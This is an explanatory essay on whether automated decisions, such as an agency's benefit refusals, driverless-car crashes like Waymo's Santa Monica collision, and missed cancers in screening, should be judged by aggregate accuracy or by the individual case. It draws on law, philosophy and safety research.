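If all judgement involves generalising, treating someone as an individual can't mean ignoring statistics. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. If Ana had stated on her form that her job was over, and the agency's software had discarded the statement, the agency would have failed to treat her as an individual. But if the only evidence that her job had ended was a notice that hadn't yet arrived, the agency treated her as an individual and still got her claim wrong.

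Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), connects the idea to autonomy. A decision-maker should give reasonable weight to how people have shaped their own lives, and shouldn't treat their future choices as if they had no say in them. This matters more for predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend than for Ana's past income. Cen and Raghavan make the related point that a college relying on a prediction holds an applicant responsible for how earlier, similar students performed.

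Their proposed right to be an exception to a data-driven rule asks for more than individual treatment. A decision-maker would have to consider three factors before relying on the rule:

- **Individualization** is how far the rule takes account of this person's circumstances.
- **Uncertainty** is how unsure the prediction remains. More information can reduce some of it, but some comes from events that nobody can yet know.
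- **Harm** is what the decision could do to the person, and it determines how much of the other two is acceptable.

Cen and Raghavan use an extreme example to show why individualization isn't enough. Suppose someone must decide whether to lock up a newborn for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. A model could use every fact available at birth, and its prediction could still be far too uncertain to justify such a harm.

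Someone who invokes the right doesn't have to prove that the decision was a mistake. If a court sentenced people by flipping a coin, some would get the sentence they deserved, but the method would still have violated their right. A decision can also be wrong without violating the right. If the agency had checked Ana's file carefully, found only a payroll record of a kind that is rarely wrong, and had no warning about hotel workers, it might have respected her right and still refused her wrongly.

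Cen and Raghavan suggest a three-step procedure for contesting a decision, modelled on US employment discrimination cases. The claimant first shows that the decision-maker neglected one of the factors. The decision-maker can answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The claimant can then propose an alternative without those drawbacks. Ana might propose that staff phone the employer whenever a hotel worker's statement conflicts with a payroll record.

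The right would put the burden on the agency to show that its model suited her case. At present, they argue, claimants often face a defence based on high average accuracy, which is hard to rebut from a single case. The law already requires individual consideration in a few settings, such as before a death sentence in the United States.

Cen and Raghavan don't say how to measure harm. They advise erring on the side of less harm when uncertainty is too high, which is clear enough when the choice is between paying a benefit and refusing it. But this gives little guidance to a social worker deciding whether to remove a child from a family, since either choice could do serious harm.

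### When more attention produces more errors

Giving each person more individual attention can also make decisions worse. Smart concedes that if his sailor often makes mistakes in the direct calculation, it may be better to trust the almanac even when his own result differs. Smart adds that people tend to miscalculate in their own favour, and a caseworker who has just met a sympathetic claimant may have a similar bias.

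Suppose caseworkers decide 95% of claims correctly, and their errors have nothing to do with the model's. The table shows what happens if their decisions replace the model's, either for all 100,000 claims or only for the 10,000 refusals:

| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Caseworkers, all claims (95% right) | 4,540 | 460 | 5,000 |
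| Caseworkers, refusals only (95% right) | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Caseworkers, refusals only (90% right) | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Having caseworkers decide everything would increase errors more than sixfold. But having them recheck only the refusals would reduce errors as long as they are right more than 92% of the time, because 8% of the refusals are already wrong.

Even caseworkers who are right only 90% of the time may be worth having. They raise total errors from 800 to 1,000 but cut wrong refusals from 800 to 80. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong payment, total harm falls from 3,200 units to 1,240. The objection therefore holds only if all errors count about equally, or if the reviewers are much worse than the model.

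The calculation also assumes that caseworkers see the same file as the model. Ana's late notice is new information, and an official who reads it can see that she was entitled without having better judgement than the model.

Adding detail to the model itself can also make its predictions less reliable, because fewer past cases then resemble each new one. Cen and Raghavan recognise this, and their right is better for not requiring as much individualization as possible. The right's extra scrutiny is meant for harmful decisions, so the agency would have little reason to reopen its 90,000 grants.

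### Bad luck and blame

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses two claimants, and both refusals were equally reasonable. One claimant borrows money from her sister for a month, and the other loses her home. People often blame the agency more for the second refusal, which seems unfair because the agency acted no differently. This problem is called moral luck, and Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made it well known in 1976.

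Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child does, he will have little to reproach himself for, even though he was equally careless. Nagel thought that we believe people deserve blame only for what they control but don't consistently judge them that way.

Williams considered a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders would tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse about it than they did. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. An agency doesn't feel agent-regret, but its staff can still recognise that the agency, not a bystander, refused Ana. They have reason to apologise and explain what happened even if nobody deserves blame.

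A reviewer is safest judging the agency's conduct by what it knew and could have found out at the time, and using the actual harm to decide what the agency should do for Ana. The loss of a home can also be a good reason to investigate more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that the refusal was careless.

### Compensation without wrongdoing

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), Joel Feinberg describes a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker did the right thing and should still pay for the furniture.

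The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). During a violent storm, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court said the shipowner wouldn't have had to pay if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock.

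The agency could say that Ana's case is more like the disabled ship, since nobody chose to sacrifice her. She could answer that the agency knowingly accepted about 800 wrong refusals a year in exchange for cheaper and faster decisions. It didn't know who would be wrongly refused, but it kept the benefits of a policy that harmed them. Her answer seems better, at least if the agency could have predicted the losses and can afford to cover them.

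Endörfer defends compensation of this kind with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a falling aircraft part. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each person they injure, or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. For ten million people, both schemes cost about $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person before anyone gets hurt. Someone who considers only people's prospects before the accident has no reason to prefer the first scheme. Endörfer finds it callous to refuse Jeb compensation for his injury on the grounds that he has already received 50 cents.

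A defender of the ex ante view could answer that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000 each, would change their minds. Contractualists can't reject these payments just because they would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, since they can't simply add up small costs to many payers. The defender could also answer that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. If the duty is only to drive Jeb to hospital, Endörfer still considers this callous. If it is to provide help worth $500,000, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

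The same calculation applies to Ana's agency. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the claimant an average of $300 in bank charges and late fees, on top of the missing benefit. Compensating all 800 people would cost $240,000, or $2.40 per claim. If the agency says that Ana already benefited from the model's quicker service, it is offering her the equivalent of Jeb's 50 cents.

A promise to pay doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer considers a rule that would let people fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs, as long as they compensated anyone they hit. This would be wrong however much they paid, and so is discrimination. An agency therefore can't justify running a model it knows to be discriminatory by promising to compensate the people harmed.

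Money also can't make up for a death. Endörfer accepts that this makes the ex post view very demanding, but the view can still allow a risk when more people would die otherwise. Ambulances, for example, may break traffic rules if they save more people than they run over. A driverless car that causes fewer deaths than human drivers could be justifiable for the same reason, though not if its only advantage were a cheaper ride.

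## Legal fault: the fleet's record or the conduct in one crash

After an accident, a court usually orders compensation only if the victim proves careless conduct or a defective product. An organisation with a good overall record will want to use that record in its defence, as Ana's agency did. Lawyers have debated this defence most for driverless cars, because a fleet can injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still injure some.

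### Careless conduct and unsafe design

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the harm. The standard is the level of care the law requires of someone in the defendant's position. For a driver, it is the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances.

The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If a precaution costs B, and leaving it out adds a probability P of a loss L, then leaving it out is negligent when

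B < P × L.

Suppose slowing down delays a driver by ten seconds, worth about 10 cents, and hitting a child would do $1 million of harm. If slowing down outside a school lowers the chance of hitting a child by one in a million, the precaution is worth $1, and a driver who doesn't take it is negligent. On an empty road at night, slowing down might lower the chance by one in 100 million. The precaution is then worth one cent, and the driver can reasonably keep going at the same speed. Negligence depends on the risk on this street at this hour, as it stood before any crash, so the driver's average risk per mile matters little.

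In a claim about defective design, the victim argues that the product was not reasonably safe. Many US courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Such a claim concerns every copy of the product. (If one unit departs from its own design, for example because a worker fitted a brake badly, lawyers call that a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was.)

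A decent overall record doesn't rule out a design defect. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld a verdict against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto, which had ruptured when another car hit the Pinto from behind. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the Pinto's total death rate was similar to that of other small cars. But its share of deaths in rear-end fires was about twice its share of cars on the road.

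The driver of a driverless car is part of the product, so a victim who thinks the car approached a school too fast could claim careless driving or bad design. The choice affects what they have to prove. A design claim usually needs experts to examine the software and propose a better version, whereas a claim about a human driver needs evidence of what the driver did.

### One driver for the whole fleet

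Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should judge most such crashes by the fleet's data. A single operating system drives every car in the fleet, so in effect the fleet has one driver. If a car crashes while the system is fully functioning, Geistfeld would have courts evaluate the system's driving by the whole fleet's performance, regardless of the circumstances of that crash.

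Geistfeld proposes that a manufacturer meets its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before launch shows that its fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Suppose conventional cars would injure 100 people over some distance and the driverless fleet injures 50. Under his proposal, none of the 50 could win a claim about the design, provided that the system was working properly and the manufacturer had warned consumers about the remaining risk. He suggests using the annual insurance premium, which insurers would calculate from the fleet's data, as the warning.

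The manufacturer would still be liable for broken hardware and programming errors and, with some qualifications, for hacking. It would also have to give bystanders the same weight as its customers when designing the system. That duty matters because a pedestrian never agreed to the risk, even if the passenger was warned.

The best argument for the proposal is that a change that would have prevented one crash can cause others. For example, if a manufacturer made its cars brake harder whenever they were unsure whether an object was a person, it might spare 10 pedestrians a year but injure 30 people in rear-end collisions. A jury that hears from one of the 10 pedestrians may well find that the car should have braked harder. If the manufacturer then changes the setting, 20 more people will be hurt each year overall, and the next jury may hear from someone whose car braked too hard. Human drivers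 are different because a verdict against one doesn't change how all the others drive.

A weakness of the proposal is that it relies on a clear line between a malfunction and the remaining risk of a system that works. In conventional software, an error is a departure from what the programmers intended. A model that has learned to drive from data may contain no line of code that sets its speed outside a school. If it drives past a stopped school bus, a court could call this a malfunction and hold the manufacturer strictly liable, or call it part of the accepted risk and leave the victim with no design claim. The fleet's average can't show whether the failure was a system fault or an expected error.

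### Why a lower net risk may not be enough

Car companies often use a weaker threshold than Geistfeld's, called positive risk balance. It requires driverless cars to do no more harm overall than human drivers, and ideally less. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing such cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider it necessary but insufficient. Their 2024 paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, begins with the difficulty of measuring it.

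A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads, in similar weather and in similar cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet could appear safer than human drivers just because of the roads it uses. New cars also have equipment such as automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A computer could therefore drive worse than a human would in the same car and still have a better safety record than the average human in an older one. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

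Deaths are also too rare to count quickly. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one per 74 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when N is about 3/r. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 444 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least twice as safe as the US average. No manufacturer could do this before launch. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them comes sooner, but predicting deaths from injuries requires further assumptions. One faulty software update could also cause a cluster of deaths across the fleet, which is unlikely among human drivers because they fail independently.

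Koopman and Widen would still object if the measurements were perfect. In one of their examples, driverless cars halve road deaths, but everyone the cars kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets would meet Geistfeld's threshold. The first transfers risk to an identifiable group, much as the benefits model did with hotel workers, and the second breaks a rule that it could easily have followed.

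NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, treats a behaviour or design as a safety defect if the agency can link it to a pattern of harmful events. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the agency has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk in these decisions. One recall concerned software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal whatever the cars' overall crash rate.

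*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called "computer driver". If the software caused harm by driving in a way that would be negligent for a human, the victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The manufacturer could use the usual defences, including that the victim was partly to blame. US states would continue to regulate drivers, and the federal government equipment.

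This proposal works for the braking example. A prudent driver also has to consider the car behind, so the manufacturer could show what harder braking would have risked on that road at that moment. If a court still found the driving negligent, the manufacturer could pay damages to the 10 pedestrians and keep the setting that injures fewer people, like the shipowner who paid for the dock.

A manufacturer that is liable whenever its software does worse than a careful human still benefits when the software does better, because nobody sues over a crash that didn't happen. Someone who shares Geistfeld's view could object that the manufacturer gets no credit for those better decisions. But suppose human drivers would have caused 100 injury crashes, 60 of them negligently, and the fleet causes 18, six of which would count as negligent. The manufacturer pays for six crashes, where drivers and their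 insurers would have paid for 60. Its bill could still be a problem if juries award more against a large company than against a motorist, or if manufacturers can't predict what juries will call negligent. Those problems would justify making the standard clearer, perhaps with caps on damages, but not denying a claim to victims of the six negligent crashes.

### A human driver with a clean record

A driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't escape liability by proving that they had driven for 30 years without an accident. In US federal courts, the rules of evidence generally don't let a party use someone's character, such as being a careful person, to prove how they behaved on a particular occasion, though they do allow evidence of habits, such as always stopping at a certain crossing. A clean record may earn the driver a lower insurance premium or a lighter sentence, but these are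 separate from whether they owe the victim compensation.

One reason not to excuse a careless crash because of the fleet's good record is that the record concerns other journeys. It can be evidence against carelessness when nobody knows what happened, but it adds almost nothing once a camera has recorded the car passing the red light. Another reason is that such an excuse would let people who had been careful in the past be careless later, even when they hurt someone else on the road.

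Geistfeld's argument depends on a difference between software and human drivers. A human's attention varies, so someone can drive well for 30 years and then badly for one second. The same software produced both the good record and the crash, so its record is more informative than a person's. However, most of the record consists of easy miles, which raises the reference class problem again, this time for miles rather than people. A fleet may drive hundreds of millions of easy miles and only rarely meet a child who runs out between cars outside a school, so its average is weak evidence of how well it handles that situation.

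### Defects that a whole product group shares

In the *Boston Scientific* case, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015 that a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to a group or production series with a potential defect. The manufacturer had discovered that a component in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early, and it recommended replacing them. Two German patients had the operation, but no expert examined the removed pacemakers, so nobody knew whether those two devices were faulty. The patients' insurer sued for the cost of the operations. In its decision, the court considered how vulnerable these patients were and how much safety they were entitled to expect.

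The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps this approach in its preamble, which gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can then try to disprove the defect.

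Cars that run the same software version are more like a production series than pacemakers are, because every copy of the software is identical. Proof that a version misjudges children near parked cars could help anyone such a car hits in that situation, although it isn't yet clear how far courts will extend the reasoning in *Boston Scientific* beyond medical devices. In that case, a known problem in the series counted against each pacemaker, but a low failure rate across the series wouldn't have cleared a pacemaker that had failed.

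### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and had nobody in it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

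After dropping off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, the car turned left and drove up 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the side of the road. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but an adjacent 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away, or 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

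In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo stated that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a car hits with more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

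Koopman objected that a careful human driver wouldn't have needed an emergency stop. According to Axios's *Robot vs. human*, he argued that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. His point about speed is stronger than his point about the route, because the car had a passenger to drop off at the school and could at most have left by a different street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's own investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car used appropriate caution in these conditions and whether it kept to the speed limits.

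A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. If a car brakes with constant deceleration a over a distance d, its speed on impact is given by

v²(impact) = v²(approach) − 2ad.

In miles per hour, braking reduced the square of the Waymo car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. For Waymo's hypothetical human, who reacts later, the reduction is 17² − 14² = 93. Suppose the girl had appeared at the same distance in front of a slower car:

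| Approach speed | Impact speed with the Waymo car's braking | Impact speed with the attentive human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops before reaching her | At most 11 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops before reaching her | At most 3 mph |

The figures for the human are upper limits because a slower car covers less ground before the brakes come on. Real brakes also take a moment to reach full force, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when the girl stepped out. Still, judging by the table, Waymo and Koopman could both be right. The software reacted much better than a human already driving at 17 mph would have, but a human who had slowed to 10 mph might have hit the girl more gently than the software did, or not at all.

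### When the decision began

Waymo's comparison gave the human the same approach speed because the company's established reference model, a simulated driver called NIEON, covers only the emergency response. NIEON stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes it as an always-attentive driver who doesn't exist in the human population. The paper separates conflict avoidance, such as keeping to a sensible speed near hidden hazards, from collision avoidance, meaning emergency braking or steering once a conflict has arisen. NIEON models only collision avoidance and "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test, including its speed.

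This makes sense for measuring reactions. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, simulated 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which another road user did something unexpected. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. Because both drivers entered each conflict in the same way, the difference came from their responses.

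In a dispute about one crash, the same feature leaves out part of the victim's complaint. If the car was going too fast for a street full of schoolchildren, the human driver in the model is going too fast as well. A court would normally consider a human driver's earlier conduct, so someone who brakes perfectly but was driving too fast to stop in time can still be negligent. Ana's refusal raises a similar issue. The AI's reading of her file may have been sensible, but the agency had already decided that nobody would phone employers to check.

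Waymo didn't name the model behind its 14 mph figure. It was probably NIEON, because the news article *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) describes it as the predecessor of a model that the company introduced in June 2026. Waymo (2026) presents the newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), as a benchmark for a careful and competent human. Unlike NIEON, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict. Waymo's announcement did not include a ReD result for the Santa Monica crash.

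*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind ReD. The simulated driver keeps predicting what other vehicles might do and chooses the actions it expects to bring the fewest unwelcome surprises. The researchers compared it with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car drifts across the road, or a car pulls out at a junction. None of these involved a pedestrian. The researchers also set the simulated driver's starting speed in the braking-car tests, so those tests don't establish how slowly it would pass a school.

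ReD also reproduces human limits. When an oncoming car headed straight at it, it crashed in 82% of simulations, and most people who faced this situation in a driving simulator crashed too. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, it crashed in 52%. A model like this can accurately predict what attentive people do, but the standard of care concerns what they ought to do. If most parents drove past the school at 25 mph, an accurate model of them would too, and a court could still find that speed careless.

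To use ReD in the Santa Monica case, an investigator could start the simulation when the car pulled away from the stop sign, with the queue and the children in view, and let the model set the speed. They would first have to check the model against careful drivers on similar streets. Official findings may help establish what a careful driver would have done, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026.

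### The crash and the fleet's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance, a reduction of 82%, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This implies about 185 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports an earlier analysis that found 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, so there is no sign that the fleet as a whole has shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians.

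The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found an advantage over human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study was possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which other major robotaxi operators don't, according to Axios's *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, some because they were duplicates.

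An 82% reduction makes the fleet more than five times as safe as human drivers for injuries of any severity, which is well above Geistfeld's threshold. He would want this evidence before the launch. But if a court accepted the later data and the software worked as intended in Santa Monica, the girl would have no claim based on its design, even if 17 mph was too fast.

Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the main issue would be the approach speed, and the fleet's 270 million miles would hardly come up. The girl's lawyers would point to the school, the time of day and the hidden gap between the vehicles. Waymo would reply that its car was driving 8 mph below the limit and that the girl ran into its path. A court might reduce her compensation because she ran out, though courts generally expect a nine-year-old to be only as careful as other children of that age.

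The second approach fits this dispute better. The fleet's record is strong evidence that Santa Monica is safer with Waymo's cars than with the human drivers they replace, and a regulator deciding whether to allow them should weigh it heavily. But the 82% in Waymo's figures would be the same whether its cars always or never slowed to 10 mph beside a school queue, because they drive so few of their miles beside one.

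### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The first aim sets a standard for how the cars drive. It is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The second aim is an overall comparison, a form of positive risk balance.

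The UK government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, contains ten draft principles. Vehicles should, for instance, obey traffic laws, respond to hazards proactively and behave predictably. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would rule out Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet that kills only children near school buses.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and gave several reasons against including one. Vehicles need authorisation before they have driven far enough to provide the data. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Behaviour, by contrast, can be tested before launch in a simulator, on a track or in traffic. Members of the public in workshops also tended to describe careful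 and competent driving in terms of behaviours rather than a statistic.

The shortage of data is a serious obstacle to judging a fleet by its record. Koopman and Widen give a British death rate of one per 192 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 576 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least that safe. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 115 years.

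Tests of behaviour also have a gap, because a car could pass every test and still fail in a rare situation that no examiner had thought of. That weakens the government's assumption that the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. The Act partly covers this gap by requiring the government to monitor the fleet and publish a yearly report, which would include progress on both aims.

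The principles are mainly for authorising vehicles, but the government suggests they could also help a regulator decide whether to investigate a collision or impose a sanction. If the Santa Monica crash had happened in Britain under the draft, the regulator could have asked whether the car predicted the hazard and took particular care around children. Waymo's 14 mph figure wouldn't show whether it did, because the comparison starts when the girl appears. The draft also requires comparisons with human drivers to reflect similar places and circumstances, and to use drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. It doesn't specify how fast such a driver would pass a school queue, so the regulator would still have to judge that.

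Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine. The government kept it, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and partly to match planned international rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government expected to have the full system in place by late 2027.

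An injured person in Britain wouldn't have to wait for the regulator's verdict to get compensation. Under a 2018 law, if an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim without proof of negligence or a defect. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and it can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

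## Missed cancers: how medicine judges single errors in screening

Cancer screening programmes have faced disputes of this kind for decades. They test large numbers of healthy people, find many cancers early and miss others. If a woman finds a lump a year after a clear mammogram, the programme's detection rate doesn't show whether her radiologist was careless. But the programme has usually kept the mammogram, so other radiologists can review it.

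### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening test and before the next test is due. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) found that most programmes screening every two years report 8 to 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screens. In most studies, they make up around 17% to 30% of all breast cancers among women who take part in screening.

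Many programmes classify these cases by comparing the screening mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis. The shares below come from a Spanish study of 1,012 interval cancers:

| Category | What the reviewers see | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True interval | Nothing at screening, but a visible cancer at diagnosis | 48% |
| Occult | Nothing on either mammogram | 11% |
| Minimal signs | A subtle change at screening that probably didn't justify more tests | 17% |
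| Missed | A visible cancer that the radiologist overlooked or misinterpreted | 23% |

Most studies put the missed share at 20% to 25%. Only these cases suggest that the radiologist made a mistake. To separate them from cases with minimal signs, a reviewer has to judge what the radiologist should have done, and that is hard to judge fairly when the reviewer already knows where the tumour appeared.

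### Re-reading with and without hindsight

Several studies have had radiologists re-read interval cancers with different amounts of information. McCann (1999) summarises a Swedish one in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) reports a Norwegian one, and Houssami and Hunter describe an experiment by Ciatto and colleagues. The smallest is *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne, 2006).

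| Study | Interval cancers | Called missed, less informed reviewers | Called missed, more informed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 59 | 12–15% | 25–27% |
| Norway | 231 | 20% | 36% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | 24% | 42% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 14% | 29% |

In Stockholm, reviewers first saw the 59 cancers mixed with 416 other mammograms, nearly all normal. The share they judged missed almost doubled when they saw only interval cancers. Ciatto's six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. They began with no information, then learned that the set included interval cancers, and finally saw the mammograms taken at diagnosis as well. Seeing the images repeatedly might explain some of the increase, but it can't explain the similar results elsewhere.

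Even a mixed set contains far more cancers than ordinary screening. About one in eight mammograms in the Stockholm set came from a woman with an interval cancer, whereas real screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Gordon and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by changing the labels on old films and slipping them into radiologists' daily work, no more than one a day. The radiologists classified three of the 21 cancers as missed, compared with six in the usual review, when they knew they were being tested. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

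The share also depends on how "missed" is defined. In the Norwegian study, it fell to 1.3% when a cancer counted as missed only if reviewers had scored it as probably malignant or worse.

Knowing the outcome can also change a radiologist's view of their own work. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 instances in which a radiologist reviewed a mammogram they had previously cleared. In 53, the radiologist now wanted to recall the woman for more tests. A high figure was likely because the study included only cancers that reviewers had found visible in retrospect.

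A reviewer can flag a mammogram from a woman with an interval cancer without having found the cancer. In the mixed Stockholm review, two of the three reviewers picked the wrong place almost as often as the right one. The three would also have recalled 3%, 8% and 11% of the women with normal mammograms. Someone who recalls 11% of healthy women will flag some interval cancers by luck, so a re-reading should record both the location each reviewer marks and the false alarms.

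*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a practical way to limit hindsight. Five Norwegian radiologists first read 110 negative screening examinations blind, all from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. The 53 examinations that all five scored as normal counted as true negatives, and the radiologists discussed only the other 57, with the later images and laboratory findings in front of them. Hindsight could still affect those 57 judgments, but it couldn't lead the radiologists to classify a cancer as missed if none of them had noticed it in the blind reading.

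When a missed cancer is disputed, a screening programme could ask ten radiologists to read the woman's mammogram blind, as part of their normal work. If only one recalls her for the spot where the cancer was, nearly any radiologist would have missed it. If nine do, the original radiologist needs a better explanation than that screening is difficult. A result of four or five is more arguable, and courts have had to decide what a careful radiologist is allowed to miss.

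### Bolam, Bolitho and four smears from East Kent

Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* in 1957, English courts have generally not found a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors disagree with it. In the 1990s, the House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis, so experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits and reached a defensible conclusion.

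The Court of Appeal applied these tests to cervical screening in *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). Screeners had reported four smears from three women as negative between 1989 and 1993. All three women developed cancer and had hysterectomies. The trial judge found the screeners negligent, and the health authority appealed.

The court set out three questions for each slide:

1. What was there to see on it?
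2. Could a screener using reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who knew what was visible have treated the slide as negative?

The first question is one of fact. If the experts disagree, the judge has to decide who is probably right, and support from respectable doctors for the other reading is not a defence. The other two questions concern the standard of care, so expert opinion about competent practice matters there.

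The experts agreed that Mrs Penney's slide contained four or five inflamed groups of abnormal cells, and that a screener in 1993 couldn't have told whether such changes were precancerous or harmless. The authority's experts thought this uncertainty excused the negative report. The judge drew the opposite conclusion, because screeners didn't have to make a diagnosis. They could pass a doubtful slide to a more senior checker, who could pass it to a pathologist.

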